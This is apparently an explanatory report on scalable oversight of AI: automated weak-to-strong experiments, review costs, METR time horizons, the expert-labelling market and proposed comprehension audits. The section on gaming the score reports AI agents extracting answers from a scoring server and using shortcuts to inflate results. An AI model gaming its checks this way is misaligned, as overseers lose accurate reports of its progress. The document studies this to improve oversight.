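In April 2026, Anthropic announced that AI agents had made much more progress on this problem than its own researchers had. *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, by Wen, Qiu and colleagues, describes the experiment. Its lead author, Jiaxin Wen, also led the 2024 study of misleading models.

The supervisor was a Qwen model with 0.5 billion parameters, and the student was a newer Qwen model with 4 billion. The task was to predict which of two chat replies people preferred. Two researchers spent seven days adjusting four methods from earlier work, and their best result recovered 0.23 of the gap. Nine agents running Claude Opus 4.6 then worked on the problem for five days, proposing ideas, running experiments, and sharing code and findings with each other. They recovered 0.97 of the gap after a total of 800 hours, which cost about $18,000.

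The agents had the advantage of starting with the researchers' code and putting in far more hours. They could also submit predictions to a scoring server as often as they liked and keep adjusting their methods to suit the test, so part of the 0.97 may reflect a good fit to that particular test.

One of their methods, which scored 0.78, estimates how likely each label is to be wrong. It looks at the supervisor's confidence and at what the untrained student predicts when the question is worded in different ways. For example, suppose the supervisor prefers reply A and is right 70% of the time in cases like this, while the student puts the chance that A is better at only 20%. If the two sources err independently, the combined probability is:

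**(0.7 × 0.2) ÷ (0.7 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.8) ≈ 0.37**

The method would now favour reply B. It then trains the student on the corrected labels and repeats the process with the improved student's predictions. This can correct systematic errors as well as random ones, but only where the student's predictions are more accurate than the original labels.

#### Attempts to game the score

The agents also found ways to raise their scores without solving the problem. In mathematics, the most common answer was usually right, so one agent had the student always choose it. On programming tasks, agents ran the code to see whether it worked, which made the supervisor's labels unnecessary. Others trained many versions of a model that differed only by chance and kept the one with the highest score.

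Some agents extracted correct answers from the scoring server. They changed a single prediction, resubmitted the whole set and checked whether the score went up or down. To gain the most from this method, they picked the examples they were least sure about.

The researchers had not predicted any of these tricks, and when they fixed the known weaknesses, the agents found new ones. Limiting submissions helped only when the limit was very strict, about ten over hundreds of hours of work. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) states that the team detected and disqualified these entries, so the tricks it found shouldn't have contributed to the 0.97. But agents scored on improving supervision can also exploit their own supervisors, and the team could disqualify only the entries it noticed.

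#### Moving to other tasks and a larger model

Tasks that the agents had not used to develop their methods provide a better test. On these, their best method scored 0.94 on judging mathematical answers and 0.47 on judging code, which was still twice as good as the researchers' best result. Their second-best method scored 0.75 on mathematics but made the student worse on code. The team could adjust settings for the new tasks, but not the methods.

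Anthropic then tried one of the methods on Claude Sonnet 4, using its real training system and data on which replies people found more helpful. The result improved by only half a point, which could easily have been chance. Anthropic's summary calls this method the agents' most effective, but the technical report identifies it as the label-correcting method that had scored 0.78.

According to Wen, Qiu and colleagues, the model's own preferences between the replies were too weak to correct many labels. They suspect they didn't ask for those preferences in the best way, since they made the model choose immediately, without reasoning first. This is the only one of these tests to use a model and data like those a developer uses, and it found no clear benefit, though one trial of one method doesn't rule out the approach.

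In a broader follow-up, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner had agents design training methods and data to reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour, including deception and sycophancy. The best methods significantly reduced all ten while largely preserving the models' general ability. However, Anthropic notes that the tests only approximate real misbehaviour, and that it did not check whether the improvements survive extensive further training.

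### Why a model may copy people's mistakes more readily

In these experiments, a small model took the place of the human expert. This may make the results too optimistic, because a small model's mistakes can be hard for a large model to copy. Burns and colleagues found that larger student models reproduced fewer of their supervisor's errors than smaller ones did, even though they had more capacity to learn them.

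Human mistakes should be easier for a model to copy. Language models learn from an enormous amount of human writing, including textbooks, arguments and common misconceptions, so they are good at predicting what people will say. A model trained on both an old treatment guideline and the trial that overturned it may be able to give the right answer and also predict which answer an older physician will approve.

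Training can favour the answer a physician would give over the correct one. Suppose a physician mislabels 5% of cases, always for the same reason. A model that always gives the right verdict will match 95% of the labels, while one that predicts the physician's answer can match all of them. The better a model is at predicting people, the more easily it can match the wrong labels too.

Burns and colleagues tested an extreme version by adding the supervisor's verdict to each question, so the student could simply copy it. This removed almost all of the benefit.

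| Training method | Gap recovered on the original tasks | Gap recovered when the question included the supervisor's verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | About 0.2 | 0.002 |
| Training that rewards confidence | About 0.8 | 0.046 |

Real experts don't attach their verdicts to the questions, and a model can't predict every mistake they make. The result for human supervisors probably lies between the two columns, but the experiment can't show where.

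Methods that rely on the student to correct its supervisor also fail when both have picked up the same misconception from human writing, because the student then confirms the wrong label. In the earlier calculation, the student disagreed with a supervisor who is right 70% of the time. If the student instead gives the supervisor's choice an 80% chance of being right, the combined probability rises to 90%, and the method would treat a shared mistake as one of its most reliable labels. The calculation assumes that the two err independently, which is a poor assumption when both learned from the same writing.

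The experiments may also overstate what the student can learn. The models had probably seen good human examples of similar language tasks in earlier training, so weak labels only had to bring out a familiar skill, whereas nobody has written down examples of medical judgment better than that of the best physicians. The image-recognition experiment is somewhat reassuring, because the student had never seen labelled images and still recovered 42% of the gap. But it was learning to recognise ordinary objects, which people already do well.

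Burns and colleagues suggested testing how much this matters by having third-grade children supervise the strongest models. Children make human mistakes, and adults know the right answers, so researchers could count how many of the children's mistakes the model learns.

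## Can expert time and money keep up with the work to be judged?

Carefully checked labels keep a model from learning its raters' mistakes, but checking them takes expert time. Models now finish some tasks that would take a person a week, and a developer that wants specialists to judge such work has to pay for far more of their time than it did when models wrote short answers.

### A simple cost model

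The bill for a set of expert labels is roughly:

**cost = number of answers × hours the task takes a person × share of that time a review takes × reviewers per answer × hourly pay**

Suppose a developer wants experts to judge 1,000 answers. Three reviewers, each paid $100 an hour, read each answer. Each review takes a quarter as long as doing the task, as it did for graders seeing a GDPval task for the first time.

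| | Two-hour task | Sixteen-hour task |
|---|---|---|
| Time for one review | 30 minutes | 4 hours |
| Total review time | 1,500 hours | 12,000 hours |
| Cost | $150,000 | $1.2 million |

GDPval's tasks took professionals about seven hours on average, so the share may differ for much shorter or longer work. The formula also leaves out recruiting, writing the tasks, settling disagreements and the broker's fee.

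### How fast the tasks are getting longer

METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, tracks the length of the tasks they can do, using a method described in its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. It pays skilled professionals to attempt tasks, mostly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and averages the times of those who succeed to get each task's length. It then runs a model on the same tasks and fits a curve showing how the model's chance of success falls as tasks get longer. The model's time horizon is the task length at which that chance is 50%. GPT-5's was about two hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take people 90 minutes to three hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest.

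In January, METR (2026) estimated that the horizon had doubled every 196.5 days over the whole period it studied, and every 130.8 days since 2023. METR's latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), published on November 20, uses longer tasks than before. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites a report by The Information that the horizon is now doubling about every 3.6 months, and that models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week.

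If the tasks to be judged lengthen at the same rate and nothing else changes, the $150,000 bill for two-hour tasks grows like this:

| Doubling time | After one year | After two years |
|---|---|---|
| 196.5 days | $0.5 million | $2.0 million |
| 130.8 days | $1.0 million | $7.2 million |
| 3.6 months | $1.5 million | $15 million |

At the fastest rate, two-hour tasks become sixteen-hour tasks in less than eleven months.

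The doubling time seems fairly solid. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (2026), the pseudonymous blogger ErnestScribbler allowed for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people, and the doubling time always changed by less than 10%. But in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 models and found that going from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks was much easier for models than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. This matters a great deal for forecasting what models will be able to do, but less for the cost of review, which depends on hours, regardless of difficulty.

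A more serious objection is that METR's tasks are unlike most work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares extrapolations of METR's results with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated task lengths are 33 times OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's. If the tasks AI can complete in real work are lengthening more slowly than those in the benchmark, the time needed to review them is also growing more slowly.

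METR designed most of its tasks so that software could score the results, so they need little expert review. The expense in the cost model comes from work that software cannot score, where the trend is much less certain. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR's update included some work of this kind, such as designing new AI evaluations, which METR's researchers had to score themselves. They considered none of the designs useful, though newer models such as Opus 5.5 had moved from "clearly below the bar" to "borderline above the bar" within a year. Borderline work is probably the slowest to judge, because a reviewer can't reject it at a glance.

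### Paying people to do the whole task

It costs more to measure how long people take to do a task than to review an answer, because someone has to do the whole task. If three people each attempt 40 tasks of 40 hours, they will need 4,800 hours in total, which costs $480,000 at $100 an hour. Some attempts will fail, and METR's method averages only the successful ones.

METR has struggled to get such baselines for long tasks. In a February progress report, METR (2026) said that the tasks behind its original results had mostly taken people eight hours or less. By May, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the tasks it had. When it lacks a reliable human time, it uses an expert's estimate or the time someone took while testing the task.

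Cotra, who proposed sandwiching and now works at METR, wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) that the times for long tasks are more likely to be guessed than measured. There are also fewer long tasks, so the estimates for the best models are very uncertain. Claude Opus 4.6 had a time horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. In the cost model, reviewing 1,000 answers would cost about $400,000 for 5.3-hour tasks and about $5 million for 66-hour tasks.

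The results also depend on choices in the analysis. METR (2026) reported in March that fixing one modelling mistake lowered recent models' time horizons by up to 20%. ErnestScribbler found that counting people's failed attempts would raise time horizons by 28% to 47%, and that no person had succeeded on some tasks. A failed human attempt is expensive and leaves the developer unsure whether the task is very hard or broken.

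### What can lower the bill

At the fastest growth rate, halving the bill offsets only 3.6 months of growth. How much a method helps therefore depends on whether it saves a fixed share of the work or stops expert time from growing with the amount of work.

#### Sampling

If experts read a random sample, the number of reviews need not grow with the number of answers. The chance of finding at least one faulty answer is:

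**chance = 1 − (1 − share of answers that are faulty)ⁿ**

Here n is the number of answers the experts read. If 5% are faulty, reading 90 gives a 99% chance of finding at least one faulty answer, provided the experts recognise a fault when they see it. For sixteen-hour tasks, this would cost $108,000 instead of $1.2 million.

Finding rare faults takes much larger samples. If one answer in 1,000 contains a hidden backdoor, experts have to read about 4,600 answers for the same 99% chance of coming across one. Sampling works better for measuring overall quality, since about 150 questions were enough to rank the models in EuroExec. It is less useful for training, which needs a reward for every answer, including those that no expert has read.

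The sampled tasks also keep getting longer. An automated grader can further reduce the number of expert labels needed, but Dorner and colleagues proved that the reduction is at most half when the grader is no more accurate than the model it grades.

#### Faster reviews

By Leike's estimates, reviewing a conference paper takes about 1% as long as writing one. If that ratio were enough for sixteen-hour tasks, each review would take about ten minutes, and the cost of reviewing 1,000 answers would fall to $48,000. But reviewers can save time by accepting a higher risk of missing something. First Proof's referees together spent about a day and a half on each short proof.

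AI tools may speed up reviewers without making them less careful. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot in which people had eight hours of working time to make a training script run faster, using either Claude Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, a 1.8-fold speed-up. Participants could measure their progress by timing the script, but reviewers often have no such measure. If reviewing sped up by the same amount, that would offset about three months of growth in task length.

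#### Reusing rubrics

With a rubric, experts spend time once per task instead of on every answer. Suppose a rubric for a two-hour task takes 15 hours in total, about as long as a ClinConsensus case took to write and review. Three experts judging answers directly would spend a combined hour and a half on each, so the rubric would save expert time from the eleventh answer onwards. Training often uses many more answers than that per task.

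Once experts have written the rubric, automated grading is cheap. Even with Claude Opus 4.6, Plesner and colleagues paid about 13 cents to grade a medical task, which an expert on $100 an hour earns in about five seconds. Grading sixteen hours of work would take much more computing, but an automated grader would still cost far less than an expert.

The saving lasts only until a model meets nearly every criterion. The developer then needs a harder task and a new rubric, and harder tasks take experts longer to write.

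#### Screening by AI

METR runs each model six times on every task, about 1,000 runs in total. Language models and keyword searches flag runs that may involve reward hacking, and staff flag others by hand. Several people then review the flagged runs. The evaluation still takes at least one to two weeks, partly because tasks and software break.

OpenAI's audit of SWE-Bench Pro used an automated filter that left 286 of 731 tasks for closer review. If experts would otherwise have examined all 731, the filter cut their work by 61%. About five months of growth in task length would offset that saving.

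Experts don't see the faults that a filter misses, so they have to spend some of the time it saves them checking a random sample of the work it passed.

### The market for expert work

Developers are buying more expert work. The Star's *The work of helping AI destroy work* (2026) reports that Mercor pays 30,000 contractors more than $4 million a day. That averages about $133 per person per day and, at that rate, totals nearly $1.5 billion a year.

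At $100 an hour, Mercor's daily spending would buy 40,000 hours of expert time, enough for three people to review each of about 3,300 answers to sixteen-hour tasks. Vanguard's training run used more than 600,000 automated scores. At that rate, getting as many scores from experts for sixteen-hour tasks would take all of Mercor's spending for about six months. Buying more expert hours at this scale cannot replace automated graders in training.

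In November 2026, Mercor raised another $750 million at a valuation of $20 billion, twice its valuation the year before. According to TrustList's *Mercor raises $750 million at a $20 billion valuation*, the company has more than five million experts in its network and spends three times as much on inference, the computing needed to run models, as on salaries. A company known for selling human judgment is therefore also a heavy user of AI. This doesn't mean that computing costs it more than expert work, because "salaries" may cover only its own employees and not the $4 million a day it pays contractors.

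Other brokers advertise large workforces. 凤凰网's *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026), a Chinese-language feature based on interviews with more than 30 workers, reports that Scale AI claims to have over 700,000 people with degrees. Surge AI advertises lawyers who have argued before the US Supreme Court. These claims mostly describe who is available rather than who is working. Mercor's 30,000 active contractors, for example, are less than 1% of the network it advertises.

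According to the feature, AI companies' spending on professionals' descriptions of good work totals billions of dollars. Outsiders can't easily trace this money to particular developers because contracts forbid workers to name the client, and many workers never learn who it is.

#### Lower pay and less time

Workers in the feature describe falling pay, whereas a growing shortage of experts should raise it. One writer answered an advertisement for copywriting at $45 an hour or more. On a later project, she had to write questions that the model could not answer, with no more time than she had for her earlier, easier work and for $8 an hour less. Almost every Mercor worker interviewed said that as projects went on, the requirements grew while the time allowed and the pay fell.

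One reason is that many educated people need the work. The feature reports that job postings on Handshake, a site for people early in their careers, fell more than 16% in the year to August 2025, while applications per posting rose 26%. Brokers can therefore replace people who object to the terms. They may not be able to replace leading specialists, whose judgment developers will need most as models improve.

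Tighter time limits reduce the bill in the cost model, but they can also make the labels worse. One retail specialist's limit for each task fell from eight hours to five, then to three and a half. She turned off the monitoring software and asked Copilot and ChatGPT how to change her question so that they couldn't answer it. She then asked another chatbot whether the result sounded AI-written and, if so, to make it sound more human. The developer was paying for human expertise but got something closer to a chatbot's suggestion of what models find hard.

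Another worker stopped the timer while reading instructions and kept working unpaid when he went over the time limit. A broker's records can therefore understate how long careful work takes. A developer that relies on those records will set the next limit too low.

Although these accounts come from interviews and can't establish how common such practices are, they show why higher spending is evidence of demand for expert supervision but not of whether there is enough of it or whether it is any good.

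#### Work that nobody tests

Benchmarks also cover work unevenly. In *A benchmark map of the US economy*, Mercor matched 29 benchmarks to a US government list of 923 occupations. Only 208 occupations had a task covered by at least five benchmark questions. Mercor estimates that Americans spend 90% of their working hours on tasks with little or no coverage.

| Job family | Occupations covered |
|---|---|
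| Computing and mathematics | 29 of 36 |
| Law | 5 of 7 |
| Science | 15 of 60 |
| Healthcare practitioners | 12 of 89 |
| Education and libraries | 9 of 62 |

The 90% figure is probably too high, because Mercor left out many benchmarks, including those that models have largely mastered. Mercor also sells the kind of data it found missing. Still, a gap this large is hard to explain by the choice of benchmarks alone. Benchmarks cover lawyers' work much better than legal secretaries' work, even though AI could affect both.

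### AI-run research

Computing is the best-covered field, but it is also where models produce the most work for people to check. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* notes that AI writes at least 75% of the new code at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. By August 2026, Anthropic classed 26% of its research and development as led by Claude, meaning Claude did most of a task from a general request while a person supervised and approved the result. A person can approve work without understanding it. OpenAI researcher Daniel Selsam wrote that he barely looked at raw code any more.

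*Comprehension Audits* analysed code changes in public software projects from 224 organisations with AI projects, covering at least 54,000 accepted changes per quarter. Between early 2024 and mid-2026, the median regular contributor's code output rose by 183%. Reviewers' comments per thousand lines fell to 36% of their earlier rate on changes with signs of AI use, and to 46% on other changes. These figures suggest that reviewers write about as many comments as before, or slightly more, but spread them over nearly three times as much code.

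Fewer comments may not always mean less attention. Reviewers may have less to say about routine code, or may discuss problems with an AI agent instead of leaving comments. Among changes without signs of AI use, the share that got a human review held steady at about 80%. But for accounts that submit very large numbers of changes, often with automated tools, the share fell from about 50% in early 2024 to below 30%.

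#### How a comprehension audit would work

*Comprehension Audits*, published in October 2026, proposes testing whether the people responsible for AI-assisted research understand it. The test would work like an oral examination:

1. Independent auditors with long-term access to the company choose a piece of work, such as an experiment or a change to how a model is trained. They choose some pieces at random and others because there are signs that nobody has looked closely.
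2. They study the work, then call in the people responsible at short notice, so there is little time to cram.
3. In a meeting of perhaps 90 minutes, those people explain what the work does, why they designed it that way and how it can fail. They can use AI to find and display files, but not to answer questions.
4. The auditors grade the team's understanding at the time it approved the work, not what its members have learned since.

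The team passes if, for each question about the design, code and process, at least one member can give an adequate answer, and if the team has thought properly about the results. Nobody has to explain why a neural network behaves as it does, because researchers in general don't know. If the team has a gap in a less important part, it passes on the condition that it fixes the gap by a deadline. The team fails if it has one critical gap or a pattern of weak answers about an important part.

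After a failure, the company would have to pause the release of anything that depends on the work, even for internal use, until the team has filled the gap. Repeated failures would suspend the unit's right to release anything and force it to withdraw affected releases. Individuals would not be disciplined, which should make them more willing to admit what they don't know. Teams could appeal to a review board, but the pause would stay in force during the appeal.

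For example, suppose an AI agent rewrites the code that removes test questions from training data. A researcher who can explain how the code recognises reworded questions, and which ones it might miss, would have a good chance of passing, while one who can say only that the new version scored better would fail.

The number of audits can stay small. If teams don't understand 25% of their work, 17 random audits have a 99% chance of finding at least one case. This assumes that auditors always notice a lack of understanding. If they notice it only half the time, they need 35 audits for the same chance.

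The main burden falls on the researchers. Auditors can select any piece of work, so the team has to understand all of it, and AI agents can't move faster than people can follow. This limit is deliberate, but a company whose competitors don't have it will face pressure to weaken the audits. The paper suggests binding rules for all developers as the strongest remedy. It also acknowledges that nobody has tried the audits and that the grading standards need work.

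#### Oversight methods in production

Developers' own publications mostly support the paper's statement that no frontier lab has documented using scalable oversight protocols in production:

| Method | What the developer has reported | Does it contradict the statement? |
|---|---|---|
| AI critic | OpenAI uses its code reviewer on all internal changes | Partly, but it checks finished code, not training labels |
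| Checking the checker | DeepSeek's verifiers replaced human labels late in training | Partly, but only for written proofs |
| Debate | Google DeepMind trained a model on mathematics problems | No, this was an experiment |
| Weak-to-strong generalization | Anthropic tried one method on Claude Sonnet 4 | No, the trial found no clear benefit |

The answer also depends on what counts as scalable oversight. A broad definition would include the automated graders that already supply rewards in ordinary training. The narrower definition by Bowman and colleagues, which the paper cites, would exclude a grader that applies a physician's rubric to answers the physician could have judged, no matter how many answers it grades.
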